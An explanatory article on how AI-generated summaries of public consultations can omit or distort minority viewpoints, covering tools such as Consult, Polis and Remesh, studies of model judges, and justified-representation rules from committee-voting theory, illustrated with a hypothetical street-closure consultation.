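# Ensuring AI summaries of public opinion fairly represent minority viewpoints

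## How public comments become an AI summary, and where a view can be lost

An AI summary of public opinion is a short text, or a short list of statements, that a language model produces from what many people have written or said about a public question. A language model is a program that generates text after training on very large amounts of it. Governments use these summaries to digest replies to consultations, and civic platforms and peacebuilding organisations use them to report on large online discussions. A summary must leave out most of what thousands of people wrote, so it can easily lose an uncommon view. Researchers study this problem with tools from the theory of elections, because choosing five statements to represent a thousand people is much like choosing a committee of five. They also test finished summaries against the original comments.

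The British government runs around 600 public consultations a year, some with more than 100,000 responses, according to the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025). The Incubator is a government team, and Consult is its program for analysing the responses. Another British tool, evaluated in the Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025), has processed 200,000 responses totalling more than eight million words. At 250 words a minute, one official would need over 530 hours to read them once. Officials therefore often read only the summary, and a view missing from it can hardly influence their decisions.

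Manual analysis loses information too. The Department for Transport points out that human analysts of a large consultation sometimes read only a sample of the responses. In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) think it plausible that civil servants' own summaries are lossy and biased, because people cannot reliably process that much text.

### What participants supply

A participant is anyone who contributes a comment, an answer, a question or a vote, and a submission is the text one participant contributes. In an ordinary government consultation, such as the one Canada held on its AI strategy, participants answer open questions in their own words. They don't see or vote on one another's submissions, so the organiser learns what each person wrote but not how many others would have agreed with it.

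Polis, an open-source web application, collects that missing information. Participants write statements of under 140 characters, and the software shows them in semi-random order to other participants, who agree, disagree or pass (The Computational Democracy Project, *Polis*). *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes how the software then analyses the votes. It builds a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, fills every empty cell with the average vote on that statement, and drops anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements. It reduces the table to a two-dimensional map on which people who vote alike lie close together, then divides the map into two to five opinion groups. These calculations use only the votes, not the wording of the statements.

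On Remesh, a commercial platform, participants answer open questions in their own words and then vote on a sample of one another's answers. Nobody could vote on thousands of answers, so the software predicts the missing votes. The "percent agree" score in Remesh's *The world's first collective dialogue system* therefore estimates how many participants would agree with a given answer. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) report in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* that the United Nations has used the platform in peacebuilding since 2020. They warn that a prediction of low agreement within a small subgroup may be wrong. Polis and Remesh share a pattern that *'Generative CI' through Collective Response Systems* (2023) divides into responding, evaluating and distilling.

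Small-group deliberation yields questions and spoken remarks instead. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) reports that more than 30,000 people deliberated on Stanford's online platform between 2018 and 2025, in groups of ideally 8 to 15. Within minutes, software can cluster the questions from all the groups into "Superquestions" for an expert panel. The panel has time for only a few, so a small set has to represent the interests of everyone who took part (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025, *Question the Questions*). A participant's concern can be lost when the group settles on its questions, and again when the organisers choose among the groups' questions.

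### Selecting words and writing new ones

An extractive summary consists of participants' own words, while an abstractive summary is new text. Suppose a participant writes, "Close the street, but my mother must still be able to park there." An extractive summary might reproduce the whole sentence. An abstractive one might read, "Participants supported the closure and raised parking," which is shorter but omits the requirement that the participant's mother still be able to park there.

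Many systems both select comments and rewrite them. Konya and colleagues used votes to pick out participants' statements with broad support, then had a language model list the distinct ideas in them and write a polished version of each, with instructions to keep the participants' own phrases. *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025) describes a more fully abstractive pipeline, which turned 2,480 community stories into composite narratives under 190 themes, with human review along the way. The pipeline chose three to five quotes for each theme, or at most 950 in total, so most of the stories could not have supplied one.

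A summary can be continuous prose or a slate, which is a short list of separate statements or questions. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) describes making a slate as finding a fixed number of proposed ideas that fairly represent all participants' attitudes. Slates are easier to check than prose because a reader can look for which item, if any, expresses a given participant's view, whereas a paragraph may touch on that view in only a few words.

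### One hundred submissions about a street

In a hypothetical consultation, a town council proposes to close its market street to cars and receives 100 submissions. Fifty-two support the closure, for cleaner air and safer crossings. Thirty oppose it, saying shops would lose customers and deliveries. Twelve accept it only if drivers with disabled parking permits can still drive in and park, and otherwise oppose it. The remaining six write about bins and bus fares.

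**Filtering.** Software first sets aside duplicates, abuse and text that doesn't answer the question. Five of the twelve copied the same paragraph from a charity's website, so if the software counts copies once, the twelve people are counted as eight. Two others only tell a story about a parent who cannot walk far, and never mention the closure. A relevance filter might discard both, leaving six. Together, these reasonable rules would halve the group. Filtering can also help the group. The Department for Transport's tool has an optional step that flags irrelevant or incoherent responses, and users can set it to pick out personal experiences and disability perspectives as well. In Polis, moderators can remove statements as off-topic or abusive, and the seven-vote minimum excludes a participant who makes one point, votes three times and leaves.

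The next step is to group similar submissions. One common method uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that similar texts lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds the products, and divides the sum by the product of the lists' magnitudes. A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated.

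Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but this example uses two to keep the arithmetic simple. "Let disabled drivers in" is (3, 4), "let delivery vans in" is (4, 3), and "we need cleaner air" is (4, −3). The comments about disabled drivers and delivery vans score 24/25, or 0.96, while those about disabled drivers and cleaner air score 0. In this example, the permit holders end up close to the shopkeepers because both texts are about letting vehicles through, and a theme named "vehicle access" leaves out the condition that made the twelve distinct.

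Language models can also propose the themes directly. The Department for Transport's tool runs several models over shuffled batches of responses, then merges the many overlapping themes. That merging could again combine "disabled parking" and "deliveries" into one theme. Theme labels are not very stable either. In *When Models Disagree* (2026), four models labelled the same public comment under five wordings of the instructions. Their labels included "Reduced Access", "Food Access", "Access Exception" and "Access Difficulty", although they classed the comment as opposed every time. An official would act differently on a complaint about an exception than on one about reduced access.

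An AI tool can miss a theme altogether. In a blind comparison with human analysts, the Department for Transport's tool found 124 of the analysts' 165 main themes (75%), ranging from 57% to 85% depending on the question. In live use the figure was 90%, both for main themes and for the rare ones the department calls "golden insights", but reviewers started from the tool's own list, which the department acknowledges may have anchored their judgement.

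Polis would handle the comments about the street differently, but it might also lose the twelve people's view. The twelve vote with the other supporters on nearly everything, so the map places all 64 in one group. To find statements that characterise a group, the software estimates the chance that a member agrees as (1 + agreeing votes) / (2 + all votes), then divides this by the same estimate for everyone outside the group. Suppose everybody votes on "Close the street only if disabled drivers can still park", and only the twelve agree within the group, along with six of the 36 people outside it. The estimates are 13/66 and 7/38, a ratio of about 1.07. The statement hardly distinguishes the group, so it is unlikely to appear in the group's description.

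Once the themes are fixed, a model assigns submissions to them, and a person or another model writes the summary. The assignment step can undercount themes. When human reviewers corrected Consult's assignments, they added 19,047 and removed 6,498. The Incubator for AI thinks this shows that reviewers lean towards including themes. That may be right, but if the reviewers were correct, the counts on the dashboard were too low.

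A view can also be lost in the wording of the summary. "Most participants supported the closure, though some mentioned accessibility" omits that twelve people raised accessibility and that it was a condition of their support. A figure of 64% in favour would be worse, because it counts those twelve as supporters of a plan they would reject as it stands. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) gives a similar hypothetical case, in which participants split over rural clinics and urban hospitals and the summary presents broad agreement on "expanding healthcare infrastructure". In another of its examples, 200 of 10,000 comments concern a transit plan's effect on one immigrant neighbourhood, and the summary folds them into "community impact" or drops them.

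Officials who review the summary can repair much of this loss if they come across the missing view. If the council's staff read ten of the 100 original submissions at random, there is about a 26% chance that they see none of the twelve. Reading twenty reduces that to 6%. In a larger consultation, a random sample of 100 will miss a view held by one participant in 200 about 61% of the time. The Department for Transport's method for choosing the sample size aims for roughly 95% confidence that no *main* theme is missing. Its reviewers may also delete themes they consider unimportant for policy, so they could remove the view of the twelve themselves.

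Consult's reviewers spent a median of 19 seconds on each response. They marked 4.5% of responses as making a substantive point that no listed theme covered, and the rate was almost the same for participants with and without a disability. The Incubator for AI finds this reassuring because it suggests that no common theme was missing. It is less reassuring for uncommon views, since 4.5% of the 70,738 responses in that phase is about 3,200. The evaluation also excluded themes found in fewer than 5% of responses from its check on theme rankings, on the grounds that they matter less to the overall picture.

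### Omission, distortion and invention

Omission means a view held by participants does not appear in the summary. Distortion means the view appears, but the summary misstates its content, strength or number of supporters. An invented claim has no source in the submissions.

| What the summary contains | What has gone wrong |
|---|---|
| Nothing about disabled drivers | Omission |
| "Participants wanted vehicle access for deliveries and other needs." | Distortion: the view has merged with another |
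| "Some participants mentioned accessibility." | Distortion: the condition and the number are gone |
| "Participants asked for a free shuttle bus." (Nobody did.) | Invented claim |

The faults need different checks. In *Traceable by Design*, Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline for 4,322 submissions on the European Commission's planned Digital Fairness Act and tied each of its 15,368 topic labels to at least one verbatim quote. This is a good guard against invention, and it helps with distortion because a reader can compare the label with the quoted words. But the check covers only what the software extracted, so it can't reveal a view that the software missed.

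A summary can be accurate in every sentence and still leave people out. In the market street example, a summary could say, "Supporters of the closure hoped for cleaner air. Opponents feared that shops would lose trade." Both sentences are true, but they omit the permit holders, and fact-checking them would not reveal the omission. To find omissions, a reviewer has to start from each submission and check whether the summary includes its view.

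Matching even ten human themes against twelve machine themes takes 120 comparisons, so evaluators often use a model judge, a language model that scores a summary in place of a human rater. The Department for Transport used one for this matching after testing it against human labels, where it scored 0.8 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed and false matches. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) warns that general-purpose models are inconsistent and biased as judges. In the market street example, a lenient judge might accept "some mentioned accessibility" as a match for "no closure without disabled parking" because the topic is the same, and so count the distortion as a success.

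The twelve would spot the error at once if someone showed them the text. Konya and colleagues had participants vote on the finished statements, which can expose bad wording but gives little information about statements that didn't make the list. Many platforms don't do even this. According to People Powered's guide for organisers, *Using AI after a participatory process finishes*, many of the AI features used to make sense of results are visible only to administrators.

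## Who counts as a minority, and whether models under-represent them

The word "minority" has at least four meanings in work on summaries, so complaints that a summary has ignored "the minority" can refer to different people. A test built around one meaning can miss people who are minorities in the other senses.

### Four meanings of "minority"

In the simplest sense, a minority viewpoint is one that few participants hold. Suppose four residents in the market street consultation want the street closed only at weekends. They are a minority only by count, because they are comfortably off, their texts read much like those of the other supporters, and they assume that most of the town agrees with them.

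A minority view can also be one that its holder believes is unusual. One of the 52 supporters might live above a shop, hear only complaints about the plan, and conclude that she is alone in liking it. She would then tick a box saying that her opinion differs from most people's, even though she is in the majority.

In a third sense, a minority submission is one whose meaning is unlike the others. Software usually measures this with embeddings, which also react to wording. A supporter who writes three paragraphs about the soot on his curtains is making the most common argument in the consultation, cleaner air, but the embedding of his text may be far from everyone else's. Even a submission that gives a rare reason may reach a conclusion that many people share.

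Finally, "minority" often means a socially disadvantaged group, regardless of its members' opinions. For example, a wheelchair user might want cleaner air, say so in ordinary words and know that most neighbours agree. That person belongs to a minority in this sense but holds the majority view.

The twelve people who want disabled parking count as a minority in two senses, because they are few and they speak for a disadvantaged group. We don't know whether they also feel unusual, because nobody asked them. The sense an organiser chooses affects what they should check. A council worried about discrimination would compare how well the summary serves disabled and non-disabled participants. An organiser following the theory of electing committees would count supporters, regardless of who they are, to see whether a group reaches the quota, the size that earns one place on a slate.

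According to *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026), the first studies of fairness in summaries mostly looked at social and demographic groups, while more recent ones look at which opinions a summary covers. The paper cites a 2023 warning by Huang and colleagues that opinion-summarising software may suppress minority viewpoints even when the summaries are similar in meaning.

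### Three thousand opinions and a trained judge

In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Shenzhe Zhu, Shu Yang and colleagues tested whether 18 language models under-represent minorities. They studied two of the four meanings of "minority", a view that its holder thinks is unusual and a text that differs from the others.

The researchers collected 3,000 opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions. Five questions had two sides, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance for everyone, or whether it should accept more refugees. The other five were open-ended, such as what people think of tipping. Five models then wrote 750 summaries of batches of these opinions. A new group of 4,500 people rated the summaries, with six people rating each one.

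Raters first wrote their own opinion on the question, then scored the summary from 1 to 5 on how far it reflected their perspective ("representativeness"), how informative it was, how neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared the summary with a second one. The opinions and ratings form a dataset called DeliberationBank. The raters had not contributed to the summaries they read, so their scores show whether people outside the batch could find their own views in the text.

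Human raters are too slow and expensive to score every summary against every opinion, so Zhu and colleagues trained a model judge, DeliberationJudge, on 3,600 of the 4,500 raters' answers. It is a version of DeBERTa, a small language model that processes text but doesn't generate it. Given the question, one person's opinion and the summary, it gives four scores between 0 and 1. Each judgement takes about 0.03 seconds, compared with more than eight seconds for most general-purpose models. At those speeds, checking 18 summaries against 1,000 opinions each would take DeliberationJudge nine minutes and a typical general-purpose model at least 40 hours.

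The training data included comparisons between summaries, which the researchers converted to a scale from −1 to 7. They then rescaled all the scores to run from 0 to 1, so one point on the raters' five-point scale equals 0.125 on the judge's.

In the main benchmark, the 18 models, all from 2025 or earlier, summarised batches of 10 to 300 opinions. GPT-5-Mini had the highest average score over the four qualities, 0.622 (about 4.0 on the raters' scale), and the tiny Qwen3-0.6B had the lowest, 0.550 (about 3.4). Scores improved as the batches grew to about 100 opinions and then levelled off.

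An average like this is nearly useless for finding a neglected minority. If a summary scores 0.70 with 88 participants and 0.30 with the other 12, its average is still 0.65, even though the 12 are more than three points worse off on a five-point scale.

### The gap for minority opinions

To study minorities directly, Zhu and colleagues collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions: whether the Trump administration's tariffs would help or harm the country, and how AI had changed the participant's life. They also asked participants whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most people in the US. Those who answered "yes" formed the self-identified minority, and everyone else, including people who weren't sure, formed the comparison group. Each model summarised all 1,000 opinions on each question, and DeliberationJudge scored the summary against each opinion.

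For the second kind of minority, the researchers used the Local Outlier Factor, a standard method for finding data points in sparsely populated places. They turned each opinion into an embedding of 384 numbers and found its 20 nearest neighbours. The method then computes a density for each opinion:

density of x = 1 / (average, over the neighbours y, of the larger of two distances: from x to y, and from y to its own 20th neighbour)

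Taking the larger distance stops a handful of near-identical texts from producing a very high density. The Local Outlier Factor is the average density of the neighbours divided by the density of x. If the average distance is 0.5 for one opinion and 0.25 for each of its neighbours, the densities are 2 and 4, and the factor is 2. An opinion with about the same density as its neighbours gets a factor of about 1.

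For the tariff question, the researchers looked for outliers separately among people who expected a positive effect, a negative effect, or neither, and took the top ten percent of each group, 108 people in all. An outlier was therefore someone with an unusual reason for a stance that others shared. The AI question has no sides, so they first sorted the opinions into eight topics and looked for outliers within each.

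| Group compared with everyone else | Tariffs | How AI changed your life |
|---|---|---|
| People who thought their opinion unusual | up to 0.08 lower | about 0.02 lower |
| Outliers in meaning | 0.03 lower on average | 0.04 lower on average |
| Random group, as large as the outlier group | 0.001–0.002 difference | 0.001–0.002 difference |

The worst-performing model had the largest gap, 0.08, which is about two thirds of a point on the raters' scale. The outlier gaps, averaged over the models, are between a quarter and a third of a point. When Zhu and colleagues extended the outlier test to all ten questions, every model had a gap between 0.031 and 0.040.

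The random groups show that a small group does not score lower merely because it is small, so something about these people's opinions accounts for the lower score. But the opinions in a random group are also typical in length, tone and clarity, and the comparison doesn't show which of those features mattered.

These averages also don't show how the loss is spread. A gap of 0.03 among 108 people could mean that each of them is slightly less well represented, or that eight of them score 0.4 lower and the other hundred lose nothing. An official would want to know which, because in the second case the summary would almost entirely omit the views of those eight people.

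The two minorities contained mostly different people. The overlap, measured as the people in both groups divided by the people in either, was 9.0% on tariffs and 9.6% on AI. Zhu and colleagues call this strikingly low, but on tariffs, chance alone would probably produce a lower overlap. They report an "intersection rate" of 0.018 for tariffs. If that is a share of all 1,000 respondents, about 18 people were in both groups, and the self-identified minority had about 110 members. Two random groups of 108 and 110 would share about 12. So people who thought their opinion unusual were slightly more likely than others to have written an unusual text.

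The study's examples fit this. One self-identified minority opinion on tariffs expresses uncertainty and asks for more data, as many mainstream answers do. One outlier argues that tariffs are good because they restart conversations about race, but its writer did not feel unusual.

Neither method counts how many people hold a view, which is the sense of "minority" most relevant to fair representation on a slate. The Local Outlier Factor can miss a sizeable minority. Suppose 120 of 1,000 participants asked for disabled parking in similar words. Each of them would have 20 close neighbours packed just as tightly, so the factor would be near 1 and the software would flag none of them. It would also flag ten percent of participants in a consultation where everyone agreed. The results are therefore about texts unlike the others and people who feel alone in their views, and applying them to an organised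 group like the permit holders requires a further inference.

The prompt also matters. The models were asked for "an overall summary of the comments", with percentages in place of counts, and the prompt did not mention uncommon views. A model that concentrated on the main themes was arguably following instructions. Asking explicitly for rare positions might narrow the gap, but the study doesn't test this.

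### How far to trust the judge

All these gaps are differences in scores given by a model judge, DeliberationJudge. On answers it had not seen in training, its scores correlated with human ratings at about 0.48, averaged over the four qualities. For representativeness the correlation was 0.50, which means the judge's scores account for about a quarter of the variation in the human ratings of representativeness.

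General-purpose models did worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the runner-up, averaged only about 0.20. The comparison is slightly unfair because the judge was trained on thousands of ratings and these models were shown none. When given five worked examples, GPT-5 reached 0.42 on representativeness.

The trained judge also performs worse on new topics. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the exercise with two new questions, on phones in schools and flexible working, the rank correlation for representativeness fell from 0.47 to 0.20. An organiser with a new topic should not expect the judge to work without fresh human ratings. Tariffs and AI were among the ten original questions, so 0.47 is the relevant figure for the minority study.

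Model judges can agree with people much more closely on a more factual task. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (2026), three annotators scored, sentence by sentence, how well summaries of videos covered their sources. A model judge's scores correlated at 0.71 with the annotators' average, and the annotators' scores correlated with one another at 0.72 to 0.78. It is easier to agree on whether a sentence covers something than on whether a text reflects "my perspective", and averaging three people's scores removes some of their individual quirks. The raters in DeliberationBank each judged from their own opinion, so there is no comparable figure for agreement between raters. Part of the gap between 0.50 and 1 must be ordinary human inconsistency, but nobody knows how much.

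Model judges also seem better at broad rankings than at single cases. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compared human-written summaries with those of five models. Human raters preferred the human-written ones in 70% to 95% of comparisons, and the model judges agreed that these were more informative and more faithful. The judges partly favoured the models' smoother prose on coherence and conciseness. The evidence on how well DeliberationJudge ranks models is thin. Its ranking of five summarising models on representativeness had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the human ranking, and a random ranking of five would do at least that well about one time in six.

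Omissions are especially hard for automatic checks to catch because there is no faulty sentence to examine. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) compared 80 pairs of meeting summaries that differed in whether they included one fact, often a qualification or the reason for a decision. It measured how often a check would rate the summary with the omission as more suspect in a randomly drawn pair, with 0.5 being chance. Eight existing kinds of check, run on small open models, scored between 0.50 and 0.64. One of them, which asked a model eight times whether anything was missing, scored 0.55. Larger models may do better as judges, but qualifications are the kind of detail that a summary could drop from the permit holders' views.

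### Omission by the summary, or harshness by the judge

Random mistakes by the judge would not produce these gaps, because errors in both directions largely cancel over a hundred or so opinions, as they did for the random groups. Random error may hide part of a real difference, since an uncertain judge tends to predict near the average for everyone. If the judge created the gap, it must have given scores that were systematically too low for the kinds of text that minorities wrote.

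DeliberationJudge may be marking down minority opinions for sounding uncertain. Zhu and colleagues observe that self-identified minority opinions often contain phrases like "I'm not sure", and other model judges penalise such phrases. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), a judge chose the stronger of two models 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added expressions of doubt to the stronger model's answers, without changing their objective content, the figure fell to 22.8%. That judge was a general-purpose model choosing between answers, whereas DeliberationJudge is trained to match opinions to summaries, so the result may not carry over. But the example of the uncertain tariff opinion is hard to explain by omission, because if its content resembles many mainstream answers, a summary that covers those answers should cover it too.

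The outlier gaps are also similar across models, which suggests the same thing. The weakest and strongest of the 18 models differ visibly in overall quality, yet their gaps on the ten questions all fall between 0.031 and 0.040. One would expect better summarisers to lose fewer unusual opinions. A constant penalty from the judge would explain the pattern, but so would a tendency shared by all language models to follow the majority, which is closer to the study's explanation.

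A third possibility is that people who hold hesitant or eccentric opinions give any summary lower marks for reflecting their perspective, and that the judge learned this pattern from human ratings. The gap would then be a fair prediction of how these people feel, but it would not show that the summary had left anything out.

The outlier result still makes some omission likely. A summary of 1,000 opinions can't include every remark about tariffs and race, or the participant who uses AI to help brew kombucha, and a working judge should notice such omissions. The study does not establish how large the loss is, or whether the people who felt unusual lost anything beyond a few points for tone.

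Several tests would separate the explanations, and the easiest needs no new data. The 4,500 raters wrote their own opinions before scoring a summary. Researchers could run the Local Outlier Factor on those opinions and compare the scores the outliers gave with everyone else's. The most unusual tenth would be 450 people. If ratings typically vary by about a point, chance would shift the difference between the two groups' averages by about 0.05 of a point. The judge's gaps correspond to at least 0.25, so a real difference of that size would be easy to see. If it didn't appear, the judge's scores would be wrong. Zhu and colleagues report no such comparison.

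Another test would change only the tone of an opinion. For example, "I'm not sure whether tariffs will help, and we need more data" could become "The effect of tariffs is unclear and requires more data." The view and the summary stay the same, so the score should too. One could also leave the opinions unchanged and add a sentence to the summary that plainly states an outlier's view. If the judge scores representation accurately, that person's score should rise to the level of everyone else's.

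Karkehabadi and colleagues built their method on this kind of substitution, and their results show why the control for tone is necessary. They changed one fact in the source, such as "three quarters" to "two thirds", kept the summary fixed, and measured how far the summary's probability fell under a language model. The drop should be noticeable if the summary relays the fact. With up to three substitutions per fact, the method scored 0.76 to 0.83, well above the other checks. But rewording the fact without changing its meaning also moved the scores, and this effect accounted for much of the method's apparent sensitivity to meaning. When the researchers subtracted it from the single-substitution version of the score, performance fell from between 0.71 and 0.78 to between 0.59 and 0.62.

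Even a gap in human ratings would leave the third possibility open. To test it, someone has to check the summary against each outlying opinion and decide whether its point is there, preferably without knowing which opinions the software flagged.

### Newer models and disadvantaged groups

The first version of the study reported that summaries depended on the order in which the model read the opinions, so a participant's place in the file could have affected their chance of being represented. In the later version, Zhu and colleagues tested two models and found no meaningful effect of order, although their abstract and list of contributions still mention one. The study therefore no longer provides evidence that order matters, but shuffling the submissions and running the summary twice is still an easy precaution.

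The 18 models are now old, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the minority comparison on 2026 models. The closest study is *When Models Disagree*, which had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two older models sort 1,260 public comments on a rule about what American shops must stock to accept food benefits. All four were good at telling support from opposition, with average accuracies between 92.7% and 95.6%. They differed far more in the arguments they picked out. The two newer models found about 235 distinct themes each, while the older two found 162 and 137.

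More themes could mean that fewer rare arguments disappear into common ones, or only that the same argument appears under several names. The measure of overlap between the models' themes has the same weakness, because it compares the wording of the labels, not their meaning. A smaller exercise with 40 of the comments gives better evidence. After seeing all the models' labels, a human annotator revising their own often came up with a framing that none of the models had offered. So newer models have not obviously closed the gap, but this evidence is about how models sort comments, and a summary could still recover or lose a view afterwards.

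Evidence about disadvantaged groups comes mostly from other kinds of text. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) had three small models summarise life-story interviews. It compared each summary with its interview using BERTScore, which matches words by their embeddings and so gives credit for similar meanings. With one model, summaries of white men's interviews scored higher than summaries of Black men's and Black women's. With another, summaries of Black men's interviews scored lower than those of every other group's. With the third, the difference was between white men's and white women's interviews.

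Here too, the scoring may be too harsh. If BERTScore handles African American ways of speaking less well, it could give a low score to a summary in standard English that kept everything of substance. However, the summaries shared about as many exact words with the interviews in every group. This is some evidence against that explanation, because a difference in dialect should have reduced the shared words too. The models also had at most eight billion parameters, far fewer than the models a government would probably use today.

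Disadvantage can affect how people argue as well as what they say, since people without technical or legal training often argue from their own experience. *DOCKET* (2026) compared human comments on proposed US regulations with comments that language models wrote on the same proposals. Procedure was the subject of 60% of the models' claims and 16% of the human ones, and only 0.8% of the models' claims came from experience. The models were writing comments, so the result doesn't show that they would drop such claims from a summary. But an organiser can check for this, for example by seeing whether the summary of the market street consultation includes anything from the two participants who only told a story about a parent who can't walk far.

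## Justified representation: when a group is large enough to be owed a place

The theory of committee elections offers a way to decide how many supporters a view needs to earn a place in the summary. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) applies this theory to platforms such as Polis and Remesh. It treats each statement as a candidate, each "agree" as an approval vote, and the summary as the elected committee. Participants can approve as many statements as they like, and the summary has room for k of them.

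### Choosing the most popular statements

Halpern and colleagues point out that Polis fills its main list with the statements that get the most votes, which can leave out the views of even a very large minority. If 51% of participants agree with one set of statements and 49% with another, the whole list can come from the first set.

Suppose the council in the market street example asks 100 residents to vote on nine proposals for the town centre, and wants a slate of five.

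| Participants | Statements they support |
|---|---|
| 40 pedestrians | "Close the street to cars" and "Widen the pavements"; 20 of them also support "Plant trees", and the other 20 "Add cycle racks" |
| 23 bus passengers | "Run late buses", "Cut fares" and "Build shelters" |
| 22 traders | "Allow deliveries all day" |
| 15 disabled drivers | "Keep disabled parking" |

The five most popular statements are the street closure and the pavements, with 40 votes each, and the three bus proposals, with 23 each. The traders' statement comes sixth with 22 votes, so the 22 traders get no place while the 23 bus passengers get three.

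With five places for 100 people, the quota is 20 people per place. The traders agree with one another and exceed the quota but have nothing on the slate, so they have a fair complaint. The disabled drivers have nothing on the slate either, but 15 people are too few to claim a place.

Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014), in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, turned this complaint into a definition. Let n be the number of participants, k the number of places, A_i the set of statements that participant i supports, and W the slate. The slate fails justified representation (JR) if there is a group G of participants such that:

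- |G| ≥ n/k,
- some statement is in A_i for every i in G, and
- A_i ∩ W is empty for every i in G.

Justified representation (JR) requires that no group of at least quota size agrees on a statement while all its members support nothing on the slate. An organiser can check this without searching through all possible groups. For each statement left off the slate, the organiser counts the supporters who support nothing on the slate, and JR fails if any count reaches the quota. Here the count for all-day deliveries is 22, which divided by the quota gives a JR value of 1.1, so JR fails.

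JR is a modest guarantee. If three of the traders also liked wider pavements, only 19 would have nothing on the popular slate, and JR would hold. Aziz and colleagues show that it can be impossible to guarantee something to every member of a large united group, though that would seem fairer. In their example, nine voters fill three places, so the quota is three. Four candidates have three supporters each, and each candidate has at least one supporter who likes no other candidate, so satisfying everyone would take four places.

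### A greedy method that always satisfies JR

Greedy approval voting is a simple way to find a slate that satisfies JR. It picks the statement with the most supporters, sets those supporters aside, and repeats the count among the remaining participants until the slate is full. In the example it picks the street closure (tied with the pavements), a bus proposal, all-day deliveries and disabled parking, although JR does not require a place for the disabled drivers. Every participant then supports at least one chosen statement, so the fifth place can go to any other statement.

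To prove this, suppose that after five picks, 20 people who share a statement still have nothing on the slate. Their statement was available in every round with at least 20 supporters, so each statement picked must also have had at least 20. Five picks would then have set aside all 100 participants, leaving none of the 20. The same argument works for any n and k.

The greedy method has the opposite fault from counting votes, because it gives no weight to people who already have one statement. The fifth place could go to "Cut fares", which would give 23 bus passengers two places and 40 pedestrians one. Aziz and colleagues give a starker example with three places, in which 98 voters support both a and b, one supports c, and one supports d. The greedy committee includes c and d, so two of the 100 voters decide two of the three places.

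### What a group of 40 can claim

The 40 pedestrians make up two quotas, which suggests they deserve two places. Researchers have made this idea precise in several ways, which differ in how much the group must agree on and what it gets.

| Rule | What the 40 must have in common | What the rule guarantees them |
|---|---|---|
| JR | One statement | At least 21 of them support something on the slate |
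| Proportional JR | Two statements | The slate has two statements that each have a supporter among them |
| Extended JR | Two statements | At least one of them supports two statements on the slate |
| EJR+ | One statement that is missing from the slate | At least one of them supports two statements on the slate |
| Core | Nothing | No two statements would be better than the slate for every one of them |

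Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues introduced proportional JR in *Proportional Justified Representation* (2016). If a group of ℓ quotas shares ℓ statements, the slate must contain at least ℓ statements that someone in the group supports. A slate with trees, cycle racks, late buses, deliveries and disabled parking passes this test, but each pedestrian supports only one of its statements, and it omits both proposals that all 40 support.

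Extended JR (EJR), which Aziz and colleagues defined, rules that slate out because it requires at least one member of the group to support ℓ statements on the slate. Replacing the trees with the street closure meets this requirement, because the 20 people who want cycle racks then support two statements each. The requirement also applies to every large enough part of a group, so it can protect more than one member. In a group of 45, at least six people would need to support two statements on the slate. Otherwise at least 40 would not, which is enough for the requirement to apply to them as a group.

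People who broadly agree may not support exactly the same statements. Suppose the 20 pedestrians who want cycle racks turn against wider pavements. The 40 now share only the street closure, so the slate with trees and cycle racks no longer violates EJR. Brill and Peters (2023), in *Robust and Verifiable Proportionality Axioms for Multiwinner Voting*, introduced EJR+, which covers such cases. If a missing statement has ℓ quotas of supporters, at least one of them must support ℓ statements on the slate. The street closure has 40 supporters, enough for ℓ = 2, but none of them supports two statements on the slate, so the slate violates EJR+. EJR+ is also easier to check. It requires only counting, for each missing statement and each ℓ, how many of the statement's supporters have fewer than ℓ statements on the slate. No fast general check for EJR is known.

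The core protects groups in which no single statement has every member's support. Suppose the 40 pedestrians are even less united, with 15 supporting only the street closure, 15 only the pavements, and ten both of these and late buses. The slate consists of the three bus proposals, deliveries and disabled parking. Thirty of the 40 support nothing on it, but it satisfies EJR+ because only 15 of them support each missing statement, too few to claim a place. The core rules this slate out because the 40 could claim two places and fill them with the street closure and the pavements. Thirty people would go from no supported statements to one, and the other ten from one to two.

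A slate W is in the core if there is no group S and set of statements T such that |S| ≥ |T| × n/k and every member of S supports more statements in T than in W. Small groups can therefore combine their claims, even though the 15 people on either side could not demand anything on their own.

### Two methods that go beyond JR

Proportional approval voting (PAV), which the Danish mathematician Thorvald Thiele proposed in 1895, chooses the slate with the highest score. Each participant adds 1 point to a slate's score for the first statement on it that they support, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on. With the votes in the first table, the popular slate scores about 102. A slate with the street closure, pavements, late buses, deliveries and disabled parking scores 120, the highest possible.

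Aziz and colleagues proved that PAV satisfies EJR. Becker, Greger and Peters (2026), in *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections*, use a version of the argument that is easy to follow with the numbers here. Suppose a PAV slate omits a statement that 40 people support, and each of them supports at most one statement on the slate. Adding the missing statement would give each person at least another half point, or at least 20 points in total. The slate would then have six statements, so one would have to be removed.

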